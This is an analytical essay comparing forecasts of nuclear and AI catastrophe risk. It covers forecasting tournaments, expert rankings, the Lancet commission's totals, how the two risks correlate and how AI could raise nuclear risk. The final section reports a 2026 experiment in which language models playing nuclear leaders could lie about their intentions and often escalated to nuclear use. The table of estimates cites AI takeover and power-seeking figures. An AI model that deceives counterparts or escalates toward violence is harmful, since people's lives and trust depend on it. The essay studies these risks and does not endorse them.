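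But a better format doesn't seem to be enough. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The participants spent roughly 50 to 100 hours on the subject, and Karger thinks they came to understand each other's arguments well, but their estimates barely changed. The researchers also looked for events before 2030 that would bring the two groups' estimates closer, but expected even the best one to close the gap by only about one percentage point.

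Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that supports what they already believe, and do so more freely when nobody can prove them wrong for decades. As evidence, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run. These participants also overestimated how worried other people were.

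The second finding does suggest that they were poor judges of other people's opinions. The first is harder to interpret, because someone who expects dangerous AI to arrive in the 2040s should give high forecasts for 2100 and ordinary ones for 2024.

Selection may also help explain why the groups' forecasts differed. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Three superforecasters told Karger that they wouldn't take part because they didn't think the risks were real. Karger also suspects that some of the most worried experts stayed away because they were too busy trying to reduce the risks. If so, the disagreement could be larger outside the tournament than in it.

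### Why they disagreed more about AI

The two groups agreed most closely where there was the most data. Both gave a probability of about 0.004% for extinction by 2100 from natural causes such as asteroids, whose rate scientists can estimate from the distant past. The experts' probability was twice the superforecasters' for nuclear catastrophe and almost six times as high for AI catastrophe.

Nuclear forecasters were working from the same history, but they still disagreed about how to interpret it, including whether to count Hiroshima and Nagasaki in the base rate. One team found that this choice could change the estimate by a factor of ten or more.

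The common claim that participants disagreed more about extinction from AI than from nuclear weapons depends on how one measures disagreement. The gap between estimates was 2.6 percentage points for AI and about half a point for nuclear weapons, but the ratios were nearly the same, at 7.9 for AI and 7.4 for nuclear weapons.

Differing views about AI's abilities explain little of the gap. The median expert expected an advanced AI system, defined by a list of abilities, by 2046, and the median superforecaster by 2060. They disagreed far more about what would follow. The AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% or 3%. People who expected a catastrophe tended to think that companies and governments would hand important systems to AI because it was efficient. Those who did not expect one thought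 regulation and caution would prevent this.

The follow-up with 22 people found a similar pattern. Both sides gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important work by 2100. Their long-run forecasts were also close. The concerned group gave a 40% chance of a terrible outcome from AI within 1,000 years, and the sceptics gave 30%. (This included extinction, and also the loss of at least half the population together with a large fall in wellbeing.) Much of their disagreement was therefore about timing. The sceptics' 30% averages about 0.04% a year over the millennium. That is more than twenty times the yearly rate implied by their forecast for this century, although that forecast covered a somewhat different event.

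### If powerful AI arrives by 2070

After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070, in the form of cheap AI that could fully replace human labour. Under this assumption, the 78 superforecasters who answered raised their median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%. Their median was also 1% when they assumed transformative AI by 2070, meaning that world output in some year would exceed the previous record by more than 15%. For extinction by 2200, their median was 3% under both assumptions.

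The AI experts who answered raised their estimate from 2% to 6% when they assumed AGI, and from 2% to 3% when they assumed transformative AI. With just over 20 experts, the difference between 6% and 3% may not mean much.

The superforecasters' answers are hard to reconcile with their own timelines. They put the overall risk of extinction from AI at 0.225%, and the risk given AGI by 2070 at 1%. If AI could cause extinction only after AGI arrived, these estimates imply at most a 22.5% chance of AGI by then. Yet their median date for an advanced AI system was 2060, so they thought it more likely than not to arrive by 2070. They may have expected that system to fall well short of replacing human labour. Otherwise, their overall figure should have been at least 0.5%.

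### The first answers come in

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The institute published the results in September 2025 and summarised them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
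|---|---|---|
| Its actual score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its actual score on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its actual score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

This is evidence that the experts understood AI progress better, but its strength is hard to judge. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. They weren't independent, because faster progress in general would have raised all four scores together. Treating them as a single surprise and comparing the two averages favours the experts by only about 2.5 to 1.

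The experts may also have done better simply because they expected more change. In climate technology, that expectation made them less accurate. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters predicted $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. The experts also predicted that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year. The superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million.

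The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat simple rules that predicted either no change or a continuation of recent trends. Those rules were hard to beat because many of the questions were about slow trends or rare events that didn't happen.

People's accuracy on these questions was also almost unrelated to their views on long-run risk. The institute had hoped to use short-range accuracy to decide whose forecasts for 2100 to trust, but so far it can't.

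Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress since then. Todd compared several sets of forecasts with what had happened by October 2026 and found that the superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. AI solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Todd had also expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and was more optimistic than most forecasters on the same panel. AI reached 94% by September.

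Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found, however, that median forecasts for the end of 2025 were mostly close. For FrontierMath, forecasters expected 40% and the best score was 40.7%. Their forecasts for the next year were badly wrong, as the score more than doubled in nine months. Todd also notes that most forecasters, Todd included, correctly expected AI to have had little effect on overall employment and economic output by now.

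### How many quiet years it would take

Four results gave useful evidence about who had understood AI progress, but forecasts of catastrophe are much harder to check. In the XPT, the superforecasters gave a 1.5% chance that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by the end of 2024, and the nuclear experts gave 2%. No weapon did, so someone who had considered the two forecasts equally likely to be right should now give the superforecasters' forecast a 50.1% chance of being the right one.

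Larger disagreements also take a very long time to settle. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% and another puts it at 1%. The chance of a year without one is 0.999 if the first is right and 0.99 if the second is, so each such year favours the lower figure by about 1.009 to 1. After n such years the ratio is about 1.009^n to 1, which grows slowly.

| Quiet years | Odds in favour of 0.1% | Probability of 0.1%, starting from 50% |
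|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.07 to 1 | 52% |
| 28 | 1.3 to 1 | 56% |
| 78 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 255 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 326 | 19 to 1 | 95% |

The first three rows roughly cover the periods from the tournament to 2030, 2050 and 2100. Even if there were no catastrophe by 2100, when the tournament's last questions close, the evidence would favour the lower figure by only two to one. Reaching 95% confidence in the lower figure would take until the 2340s, still with no catastrophe. A single catastrophe would favour the higher figure by ten to one, which would cancel out the evidence from about 250 years without one.

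The forecasts of the XPT's own groups were closer together than this. They put the probability of nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4% and 8%, and at those rates it would take over 4,000 years without a catastrophe for the evidence to favour the lower figure by ten to one. Asking more people wouldn't help, because they would all be forecasting the same event. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, add that it is hard to find earlier events that reliably indicate long-run outcomes.

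Researchers can still use rare events with known rates to test whether people handle small probabilities sensibly. In their interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American's death would come from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez first said less than one in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning was about one in 300,000, she changed her answer to one in 70,000, close to the true figure of about one in 50,000.

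Comparisons like this can also mislead people. In 2022, showing the public the list of rare events lowered their estimate of extinction from AI from 2% to one in 30 million. But when the institute removed the rarest events, several people chose the lowest probability that remained, so they may have meant only that extinction was very unlikely. As of September 2024, the institute hadn't tried the experiment on superforecasters or experts, who are probably less easily swayed but may still be affected.

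### Do the mistakes about AI progress discredit the low risk figures?

The case for saying yes is that low forecasts of the risk relied partly on the expectation of slow progress. Teams with low forecasts argued that AI would need new breakthroughs and that AI enthusiasts had a record of being too optimistic. In 2022 the superforecasters gave only a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI existed. People who were so surprised by what AI could do by 2025 have little basis for ruling out an AI catastrophe by 2030.

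The superforecasters' defenders can answer that someone can misjudge AI's abilities without misjudging its effects on the world. The superforecasters also had reasons for their low figures that the benchmark results don't test, such as the difficulty of killing people in remote places, and an expectation that governments would regulate AI and people would defend themselves. Karger also found that the participants most and least worried about AI gave similar forecasts of its short-term progress, so differences over short-term progress can't have been the main source of their disagreement about risk. Forecasters have also been right so far that AI's effects on the economy would come more slowly than its new abilities.

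Both arguments have some merit, but they apply to different dates. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.01% by 2030 looks far too low even by their own reasoning. It comes to about 0.001% a year, whereas they gave about 0.04% a year for the following two decades, when they expected AI to be more advanced. If AI has already reached that stage, the higher figure should apply now. That would make the current yearly risk about thirty times as high, though still slightly below their nuclear figure of 0.06%.

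The figures for 2100 depend less on exactly when powerful AI arrives, but they still depend on whether it arrives at all. When the superforecasters assumed AGI by 2070, their extinction figure was more than four times as high. If their catastrophe figure rose by the same factor, it would go from 2.13% to about 9.5%, more than twice their figure for nuclear catastrophe. The institute didn't ask them for a catastrophe figure under that assumption, and the two figures might not rise in proportion.

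The two groups would still disagree if they had the same timelines. When both assumed AGI by 2070, the AI experts gave a 6% chance of extinction by 2100 and the superforecasters gave 1%.

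## Whether the estimates support a ranking

Several writers have already ranked the two risks, and they disagree. The philosopher Toby Ord put them furthest apart. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, he estimated a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. AI with goals that conflict with human ones made up most of that, at one in ten, as ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report. He put nuclear war at about one in a thousand, according to AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020). Ord therefore thought AI was about a hundred times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe.

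These estimates are personal judgements, and Ord meant them only to show "the right order of magnitude". A tenfold error in one figure would not close a hundredfold gap, but the gap would disappear if the nuclear figure were ten times too low and the AI figure ten times too high. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* adds that readers may anchor on the numbers too strongly despite the caveats.

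Ord's nuclear figure of one in a thousand is easy to doubt. Most forecasters think a nuclear war this century is far more likely than that, so Ord can be right only if such a war would be very unlikely to end humanity or ruin its prospects for good. Ord warns in *Probing the Improbable* that the arguments behind very small probabilities may be flawed, and that warning applies here. Suppose there is a 5% chance that this view of nuclear war is wrong, and that the existential risk from nuclear war over the century would then be 5%. That possibility alone contributes 0.25%, two and a half times Ord's whole figure. Ord may have allowed for it, but a single number doesn't show whether he did.

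Ord's total is close to the 19% chance of extinction by 2100 that ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite from a 2008 survey of risk specialists. But both results come from a small group of researchers, so they support each other less than independent results would. Anders Sandberg, who reported the survey with Nick Bostrom, also wrote *Probing the Improbable* with Ord.

RAND (2024), an American research organisation, assessed AI, nuclear war and four other global threats. It estimated likelihoods only "where feasible", and considered what drives each risk and whether it will change over the next decade. Nuclear war was among the risks that seemed to be rising because of human activity. RAND was too uncertain about AI to say with any confidence how much that risk was changing. These findings don't give a ranking, because a risk can rise quickly and still be smaller than one that stays level.

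In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a RAND scientist offers a personal ranking, calling pandemics and nuclear war "real, tangible concerns, more so than AI doom". This doesn't directly contradict Ord, since a danger can be more tangible without being more likely to end humanity.

### The Lancet commission's totals

In October 2026 a commission of the medical journal The Lancet presented 17 threats to human health between 2025 and 2100. It singled out two as able to cause extinction in that time: nuclear war followed by famine, and the malicious use of AI. Dockrill (2026) reports in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* that the commission left out asteroid strikes and supervolcano eruptions because they are so unlikely this century.

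For each threat, the commission modelled a plausible best and worst future and measured the gap between them in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), or years of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. Europa Press' *Las 17 amenazas catastróficas que decidirán la salud humana antes de 2100* (2026) gives 9.35 billion DALYs and 133 million deaths for nuclear conflict, and 10.4 billion DALYs for malicious AI. Both estimates already account for the probability of the event. For example, a 4% chance of a war that kills 3.3 billion people counts as about 130 million deaths.

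In the headline of *《柳叶刀》警告 ：AI比核武器更可能毁灭人类* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网 turned this into a warning that AI is more likely than nuclear weapons to destroy humanity. The totals can't show that, because malicious AI could have the higher total if it is more likely, if it would do more harm, or if governments could prevent more of the harm.

Even as a ranking of preventable harm, the order is fragile. The AI total is only 11% higher than the nuclear one, while the forecasts available to the commission differ eightfold. Anderson (2026), in *Is The World Ending?*, traces these forecasts to the 2022 tournament, which the commission's report doesn't name. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 0.4%, and the AI experts put it at 3%. With eight billion people alive, the expected deaths are 32 million and 240 million. At about 70 DALYs per death, the rate implied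 by the nuclear total, the AI figures would be about 2 billion and 17 billion DALYs, one far below the nuclear total and the other far above it. AI disasters short of extinction would add to both. CSIS's *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*, which summarises an interview with the commission's co-chair, calls malicious AI a "wildcard", which describes the evidence better than a total given to three significant figures.

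The tournament's question was also broader than the commission's category, since it covered extinction caused by AI in general, while the category covers only malicious use, including the creation of biological weapons. Much of the tournament's debate was about AI systems acting on their own. If misuse accounted for a third of the AI experts' 3%, the right figure for malicious AI would be 1%, and using the whole 3% would make the commission's AI total too high.

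Updating these older forecasts for faster AI progress would probably raise them. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, and assuming that AGI arrives by 2070 at least doubled each group's figure for extinction. The increase could offset much or all of a correction for malicious use. Anderson notes that Evan Hubinger's estimate of over 10% within a decade is more than three times what the tournament's AI experts gave for the rest of the century. But Hubinger was mainly worried about superintelligence, which isn't in the commission's category either.

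### The main estimates side by side

The table gives the main estimates as yearly chances. A dagger (†) marks every figure that is unsafe to use as a constant yearly chance. The tournament's "specialists" are nuclear experts in the nuclear column and AI experts in the AI column.

| Event | Horizon | Who judged it | Nuclear, per year | AI, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Yearly rate | Hellman | 1% | – |
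| Any nuclear war | Mixed | Rodriguez's average | 1.1% | – |
| Over 10 million deaths | To 2045 | Nuclear experts, 2024 | 0.24% | – |
| Over 10 million deaths | To 2045 | Superforecasters, 2024 | 0.05% | – |
| Over 10% of humanity dies | To 2100 | XPT specialists | 0.11% | 0.16%† |
| Over 10% of humanity dies | To 2100 | XPT superforecasters | 0.05% | 0.03%† |
| Extinction | To 2100 | XPT specialists | 0.007% | 0.04%† |
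| Extinction | To 2100 | XPT superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.005%† |
| Existential catastrophe | 100 years | Ord, 2020 | 0.001% | 0.1%† |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment | 100 years | AI researchers, 2023 | – | 0.05%† |
| Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | To 2070 | Carlsmith, 2021 | – | 0.11%† |
| AI takeover, if no other catastrophe comes first | To 2100 | Samotsvety, 2022 | – | 0.37%† |
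| Extinction, without proper safeguards | Ten years | Hubinger, 2026 | – | Over 1%† |
| AI takeover | One year | Christiano, 2026 | – | Over about 3%† |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment | None given | AI researchers, 2023 | – | 5% in total, no yearly figure† |

Every AI figure has a dagger. Most of them spread the danger evenly over decades, although it depends on future systems. Christiano's is already a yearly probability, but it covers only the year after November 2026 and would be misleading for any other year.

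The two columns can be compared only in rows that have a figure in both, and even in those rows, the tournament's specialists were different people for each risk. Only Ord and the tournament's superforecasters judged both risks for the same event and period. Comparing figures from different rows can be very misleading. For example, Hellman's 1% for nuclear war is ten times Ord's 0.1% for AI, but Ord's nuclear figure, which covers the same event as his AI figure, is a thousand times lower than Hellman's.

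There is also no estimate of the probability that AI causes 10 million deaths, the threshold in the largest survey of nuclear experts, so it is unknown which risk is greater at that level.

### Changing one thing at a time

A ranking is more trustworthy if it stays the same when the event, deadline, forecasters or averaging method changes. The tournament's forecasts allow a test of the first three changes. This table shows which risk has the higher median forecast, and by what factor.

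| Event and judges | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10% of humanity dies: superforecasters | Nuclear, ×50 | Nuclear, ×2.5 | Nuclear, ×1.9 |
| Over 10% of humanity dies: specialists | Nuclear, ×2.9 | AI, ×1.5 | AI, ×1.5 |
| Extinction: superforecasters | Nuclear, ×10 | AI, ×3 | AI, ×5 |
| Extinction: specialists | Equal | AI, ×9 | AI, ×5.5 |

For both 2050 and 2100, the superforecasters rank nuclear war above AI as a cause of catastrophe but below it as a cause of extinction, while the specialists rank AI higher for both outcomes. The superforecasters' order could change at a threshold well below extinction. For example, if half of their nuclear catastrophes and 95% of their AI catastrophes would kill more than half of humanity, the two risks would be about equal at that threshold. Including outcomes that people survive, such as a permanent loss of control, further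 raises AI risk relative to nuclear risk. This may partly explain why Ord's estimate for AI is a hundred times his estimate for nuclear war, while the superforecasters' extinction estimates differ only fivefold.

Superforecasters rate nuclear war as more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity by every deadline, though the ratio falls from fifty to less than two. Both groups rate AI as more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction by 2050 and by 2100, but not by 2030. AI's recent progress has also cast the most doubt on the 2030 estimates. Christiano's AI estimate for the coming year is higher than every nuclear figure in the table of estimates. But the slow AI timeline worked out earlier implies a 0.2% chance of an AI catastrophe in 2027, well below Rodriguez's 1.1% for any nuclear war.

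Using specialists' estimates instead of superforecasters' makes AI the more likely cause of the death of a tenth of humanity by 2050 or 2100. Both groups consider AI the more likely cause of extinction by those dates. But these comparisons use the same kind of judge for both risks. A reader might reasonably trust nuclear experts about nuclear weapons and superforecasters about AI, for instance because AI experts are partly self-selected. Those two groups' estimates put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 0.55% from nuclear weapons and 0.38% from AI, which ranks nuclear weapons first.

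Using means instead of medians could change any of these rankings. In the AI Impacts survey, the mean for extinction or disempowerment within 100 years was almost three times the median. In Lugar's nuclear survey, the mean was only about one and a half times the median, but that median was already 20%, so a few high answers had less room to raise the mean. The 2024 nuclear experts' mean is still higher than the AI researchers' mean, at the equivalent of at least 0.29% a year compared with 0.16%. However, this ranking compares the death of 10 million people with human extinction or disempowerment.

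The tournament's groups were so small that a few people could change the means substantially. If five out of 80 superforecasters gave an AI catastrophe a 50% chance, their answers would add about three percentage points to the group's mean, which could lift it above the nuclear median of 4%. Among the 13 nuclear experts, a single answer of 50% for extinction would add nearly four points to the mean, which is more than the AI experts' median of 3%.

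No ranking of the two risks passes all four tests. Ranking AI above nuclear war as a cause of extinction by 2050 or later comes closest. It fails only if the reader takes the estimates for the two risks from different kinds of judges, or possibly if the reader compares means.

### Ranking ranges instead of points

A stricter method ranks one risk higher only if its lowest credible figure is above the other's highest. For example, a risk with a range of 4% to 5% would rank above one with a range of 1% to 3%. If the first range were 2% to 5%, the method would give no ranking, because both risks could be 2.5%.

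The tournament's two groups give a low and a high figure for each risk. The last row uses the forecasts participants made assuming that AGI arrives by 2070.

| Event | Nuclear, per year | AI, per year | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10% of humanity dies, to 2030 | 0.06% to 0.12% | 0.001% to 0.04% | Nuclear |
| Over 10% of humanity dies, to 2100 | 0.05% to 0.11% | 0.03% to 0.16% | No ranking |
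| Extinction, to 2100 | 0.001% to 0.007% | 0.005% to 0.04% | No ranking |
| Extinction, to 2100, with AGI by 2070 | 0.001% to 0.007% | 0.013% to 0.08% | AI |

Nuclear war clearly ranks higher for the period to 2030, but only on forecasts from people who expected much slower AI progress than has happened. Christiano's estimate for a single year is higher than anything in that row, although it is for a takeover and not a death toll. For extinction by 2100, the ranges overlap only between 0.005% and 0.007%. Assuming AGI by 2070 is enough to separate them, so for this event the ranking depends largely on whether such AI arrives. (Participants didn't revise their nuclear forecasts under that assumption.)

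These ranges are too narrow, because each end is the median of a group's answers. In the 2024 survey, the middle half of the nuclear experts' answers spanned a factor of twenty. Extending every range by just a factor of three in each direction removes both of the clear results. James Acton doubts that anyone can estimate the probability of nuclear use to the nearest power of ten, which would justify widening the ranges further.

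The method also depends on which estimates count as credible. LeCun's estimate of below 0.01% would rule out ranking AI above nuclear war, and Yudkowsky's estimate of above 95% would rule out the reverse. A reader who counts both as credible will never get a ranking from this method, however much other evidence accumulates.

### Choosing when the ranges overlap

Overlapping ranges can still support a best guess at the ranking. A foundation with one grant to give needs that guess now, because if it declines to rank the risks, the money will probably go wherever it went last year.

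If the true figure for each risk is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale, and the two figures are independent, AI would be the higher risk about 98% of the time for extinction by 2100, but only about 45% of the time for the death of a tenth of humanity by 2100. The strict method gives "no ranking" for both, even though AI is clearly the better guess for extinction and the other comparison is close to even. Widening the extinction ranges threefold in each direction lowers the 98% to about 82%, which is still enough to act on if nothing better is available. Where the chances are close to even, choosing the less likely risk by mistake does little harm, because the two probabilities are probably similar.

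Which risk should get the money depends on how much harm each would do as well as how likely it is. If a catastrophe short of extinction kills exactly a tenth of today's population, the superforecasters' medians for 2100 imply about 37 million expected deaths from nuclear weapons and 44 million from AI, even though the median probability of a nuclear catastrophe is almost twice as high. If it kills two billion people instead, the expected deaths are about 84 million from nuclear weapons and 65 million from AI, which reverses the ranking.

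Both totals count only people alive today. Someone who also counts the loss of every future generation would put AI first in both cases, because the superforecasters thought AI was five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins describe the loss of future generations as a central argument for giving priority to preventing extinction. Critics reply that this argument draws attention away from people who are already suffering, and more forecasting can't resolve that disagreement.

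Priorities also depend on how much each risk can be reduced. If one programme could cut a yearly nuclear risk of 0.05% by a tenth, and another could cut a yearly AI risk of 0.03% by a quarter at the same cost, the second would prevent more risk even though the AI risk is smaller. Obesity tops the Lancet commission's list, with 23.1 billion avoidable DALYs, because it harms a great many people and governments could prevent much of that harm, even though it can't wipe out humanity.

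Spending a lot on AI safety can be justified even if an AI catastrophe is less likely than nuclear war. Growiec and Prettner model a planner who acts for all of humanity and weighs the wealth that transformative AI could bring against the chance of extinction. Their planner would pay heavily to reduce even a low risk, and might prefer not to build such AI if the risk couldn't be brought to zero. The planner accepts more risk if there is no limit to how much extra wealth can improve people's lives, but would still pay a great deal to make AI safer. The same reasoning would justify spending large sums to prevent nuclear war if that could also end humanity, so it supports spending more on both risks but doesn't show which should get additional money first.

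## How the two risks are correlated

Nuclear war and AI catastrophe may be connected, and work on one could raise or lower the risk of the other, but a ranking treats them as separate. People use the word "correlation" for at least four kinds of connection.

| Connection | Example | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| One event counted under both risks | An AI system's false alarm starts a nuclear war | The total, if someone adds the two probabilities |
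| A shared cause | A crisis between the United States and China raises the risk of war and makes both rush their AI projects | The chance that both disasters happen |
| One risk changing the other | AI that can find hidden submarines makes a first strike more tempting | The chance of nuclear war |
| Forecasters who are pessimistic about both | The same person gives 20% for each | The estimates, and perhaps nothing in the world |

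### A shared cause in numbers

Suppose that one year in ten is a crisis year, in which both risks are higher. Suppose also that neither disaster makes the other more likely within a year, whether or not it is a crisis year. The numbers below are illustrative.

| | Crisis years | Other years | All years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 1% | 0.1% | 0.19% |
| AI catastrophe | 1% | 0.5% | 0.55% |
| Both in the same year | 0.01% | 0.0005% | 0.00145% |

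If the two risks were independent, the chance of both happening in the same year would be 0.19% × 0.55%, or about 0.00105%. The true figure is about 39% higher because both disasters are more common in crisis years, which make up 10% of all years but include 18% of AI catastrophes.

The usual correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1, is only about 0.001 here. For rare events it is roughly

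r ≈ (R − 1) × √(p × q)

where p and q are the two yearly probabilities, and R is how many times likelier the two disasters are to coincide than they would be if independent. In this example R is 1.39 and the square root is about 0.003. Even if R were 10, the coefficient would be only 0.03, which most people would read as no connection at all. The coefficient also depends on the length of the period. If crisis conditions lasted twenty years at a time, the coefficient for a twenty-year period would be about 0.02, while R would fall slightly to 1.34.

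A ratio of conditional risks is easier to interpret. In this example, the chance of nuclear war is 0.264% in a year with an AI catastrophe and 0.190% in a year without one, so the ratio is 1.39. A forecaster who learns that one disaster has happened can use the ratio to see how much to raise the estimate for the other. Williams and colleagues used a similar ratio when they asked how an invasion of Taiwan would change the risk of nuclear catastrophe. The ratio doesn't measure how common the events are, though. Here, both would happen in the same year about once in 69,000 years.

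An invasion of Taiwan could be a shared cause of both catastrophes, but it could either raise or lower AI risk. It might push governments to rush military AI into use. It might also slow AI development everywhere, because the island is central to the production of AI chips.

### How AI could raise the risk of nuclear war

Governments seem unlikely to let a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of that decision, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* also argues that there is little danger of AI starting a nuclear war anytime soon. Most of the concern is about how AI affects the people who decide whether to launch.

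Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that warnings, images and reports can now arrive faster than leaders can absorb them. Even accurate information can mislead. In one of their examples, an AI system correctly detects mobile missile launchers on the move, and a worried official interprets the movement as threatening.

Their evidence about human judgement comes from *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), which describes survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans. Participants read about a winnable ground war with Iran that a nuclear strike on a city could end sooner, with no further American troop deaths. Support for the strike was 31.6% among people told it would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6% among those told it would kill 2 million. When participants later saw both strikes side by side, support for the larger one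 fell to 5.1%, but support for using one or the other rose to 40%.

These results suggest that people can judge badly even when they have accurate casualty figures, and that adding a worse option can make a terrible one look acceptable. AI tools that quickly generate many options could therefore do harm without getting any facts wrong. But the participants were ordinary citizens and the experiments didn't involve AI, so the results can't show how much AI would change a president's decision.

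Flawed AI-generated intelligence is another danger, and it has already caused one serious incident. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East by force after a false report circulated that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a language model to produce the report, according to Lillis and Cohen (2026) in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Officials found the error shortly before the planned operation, according to Mehta (2026) in *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error*.

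The headline of Biddle (2026), *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, overstates these facts. If the operation had gone ahead with a 5% chance of starting a war, and such a war had a 25% chance of turning nuclear (Scoblic's figure for a war between NATO and Russia), the chance of nuclear use would have been 1.25%, close to Bundy's estimate for the Cuban missile crisis. With a 0.5% chance of war, it would have been 0.125%. Analysts also make mistakes without AI, so the incident is a reason to raise estimates of nuclear risk only if AI makes such mistakes more common or harder to catch.

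### Finding the weapons that are meant to stay hidden

Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. Submarines and mobile launchers make this possible because an enemy can't find them all. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* warns that widespread sensors, AI analysis and precise conventional missiles could together put mobile nuclear forces at risk, perhaps without the attacker needing nuclear weapons.

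Small improvements in detecting submarines could matter a great deal. If a country has four submarines at sea and an enemy has a 50% chance of finding and sinking each one, the chance of losing all four is about 6%. If the enemy's chance rises to 90%, the chance of losing all four is about 66%. These figures treat the four losses as independent, although a breakthrough in detection would probably expose all the submarines together. A government that feared such a loss might launch its nuclear missiles early in a crisis, while it still could.

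An enemy that believed its forces had become visible would look for some other way to protect itself, and that could be dangerous even if the technology for finding those forces didn't work. The World Economic Forum (2018) quoted Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, as saying that autonomous systems could make catastrophic war more likely without killing anyone.

The 2024 nuclear survey by Williams and colleagues gives little support to this concern. The median participant wouldn't change their forecast of nuclear catastrophe if missile submarines became more detectable. Participants may have expected only modest progress by 2030, or doubted that an enemy able to detect submarines could also destroy them all at once. The result is weaker evidence about the effect of a much more powerful AI system that could track every submarine continuously.

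### Attacking a rival's AI project

Governments might also go to war over AI itself. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the first country to build superintelligence could dominate its rivals if it kept control of the system, and would endanger everyone if it didn't. Rivals would therefore have a strong reason to stop it.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe how rivals could escalate against an AI project. They could start by spying on it and secretly sabotaging its training, then move to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supplies, then missile strikes on the same targets, and finally wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They believe the threat of sabotage would deter any country from racing for dominance, and that missile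 strikes would probably be unnecessary because cyberattacks are easier.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence has a serious weakness. A government can retaliate against a nuclear attack after it has plainly happened, but to stop a rival from building superintelligence, it has to act before the rival succeeds. It would have to judge how close the rival was, and even forecasters who follow AI full time have changed their predicted dates by a year or more within months. Since acting too late would be useless, an uncertain government might act too early.

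Misunderstanding is also likely. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are unpredictable even without sabotage, which helps to hide an attack. This unpredictability could also make an ordinary fault look like sabotage. A missile strike on a data centre in the United States or China would be an attack on the territory of a nuclear power.

To reduce these dangers, they propose that governments agree in advance on what each step means, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections. These measures would help most if rivals adopted them before a crisis, but governments that fear each other enough to plan sabotage may be slow to agree to them.

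Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened, which is somewhat reassuring. But two cases are weak evidence, and a leader might see a rival's superintelligence as a greater threat than a rival's first few bombs.

If the threat of sabotage slowed the race to superintelligence, it could lower the risk of AI catastrophe but raise the risk of nuclear war.

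### Simulated crises

Two experiments from 2026 tested how language models behave in nuclear crises. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. On every turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced their intentions, and could lie about them.

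The table gives the share of its games in which each model reached each level.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Battlefield nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
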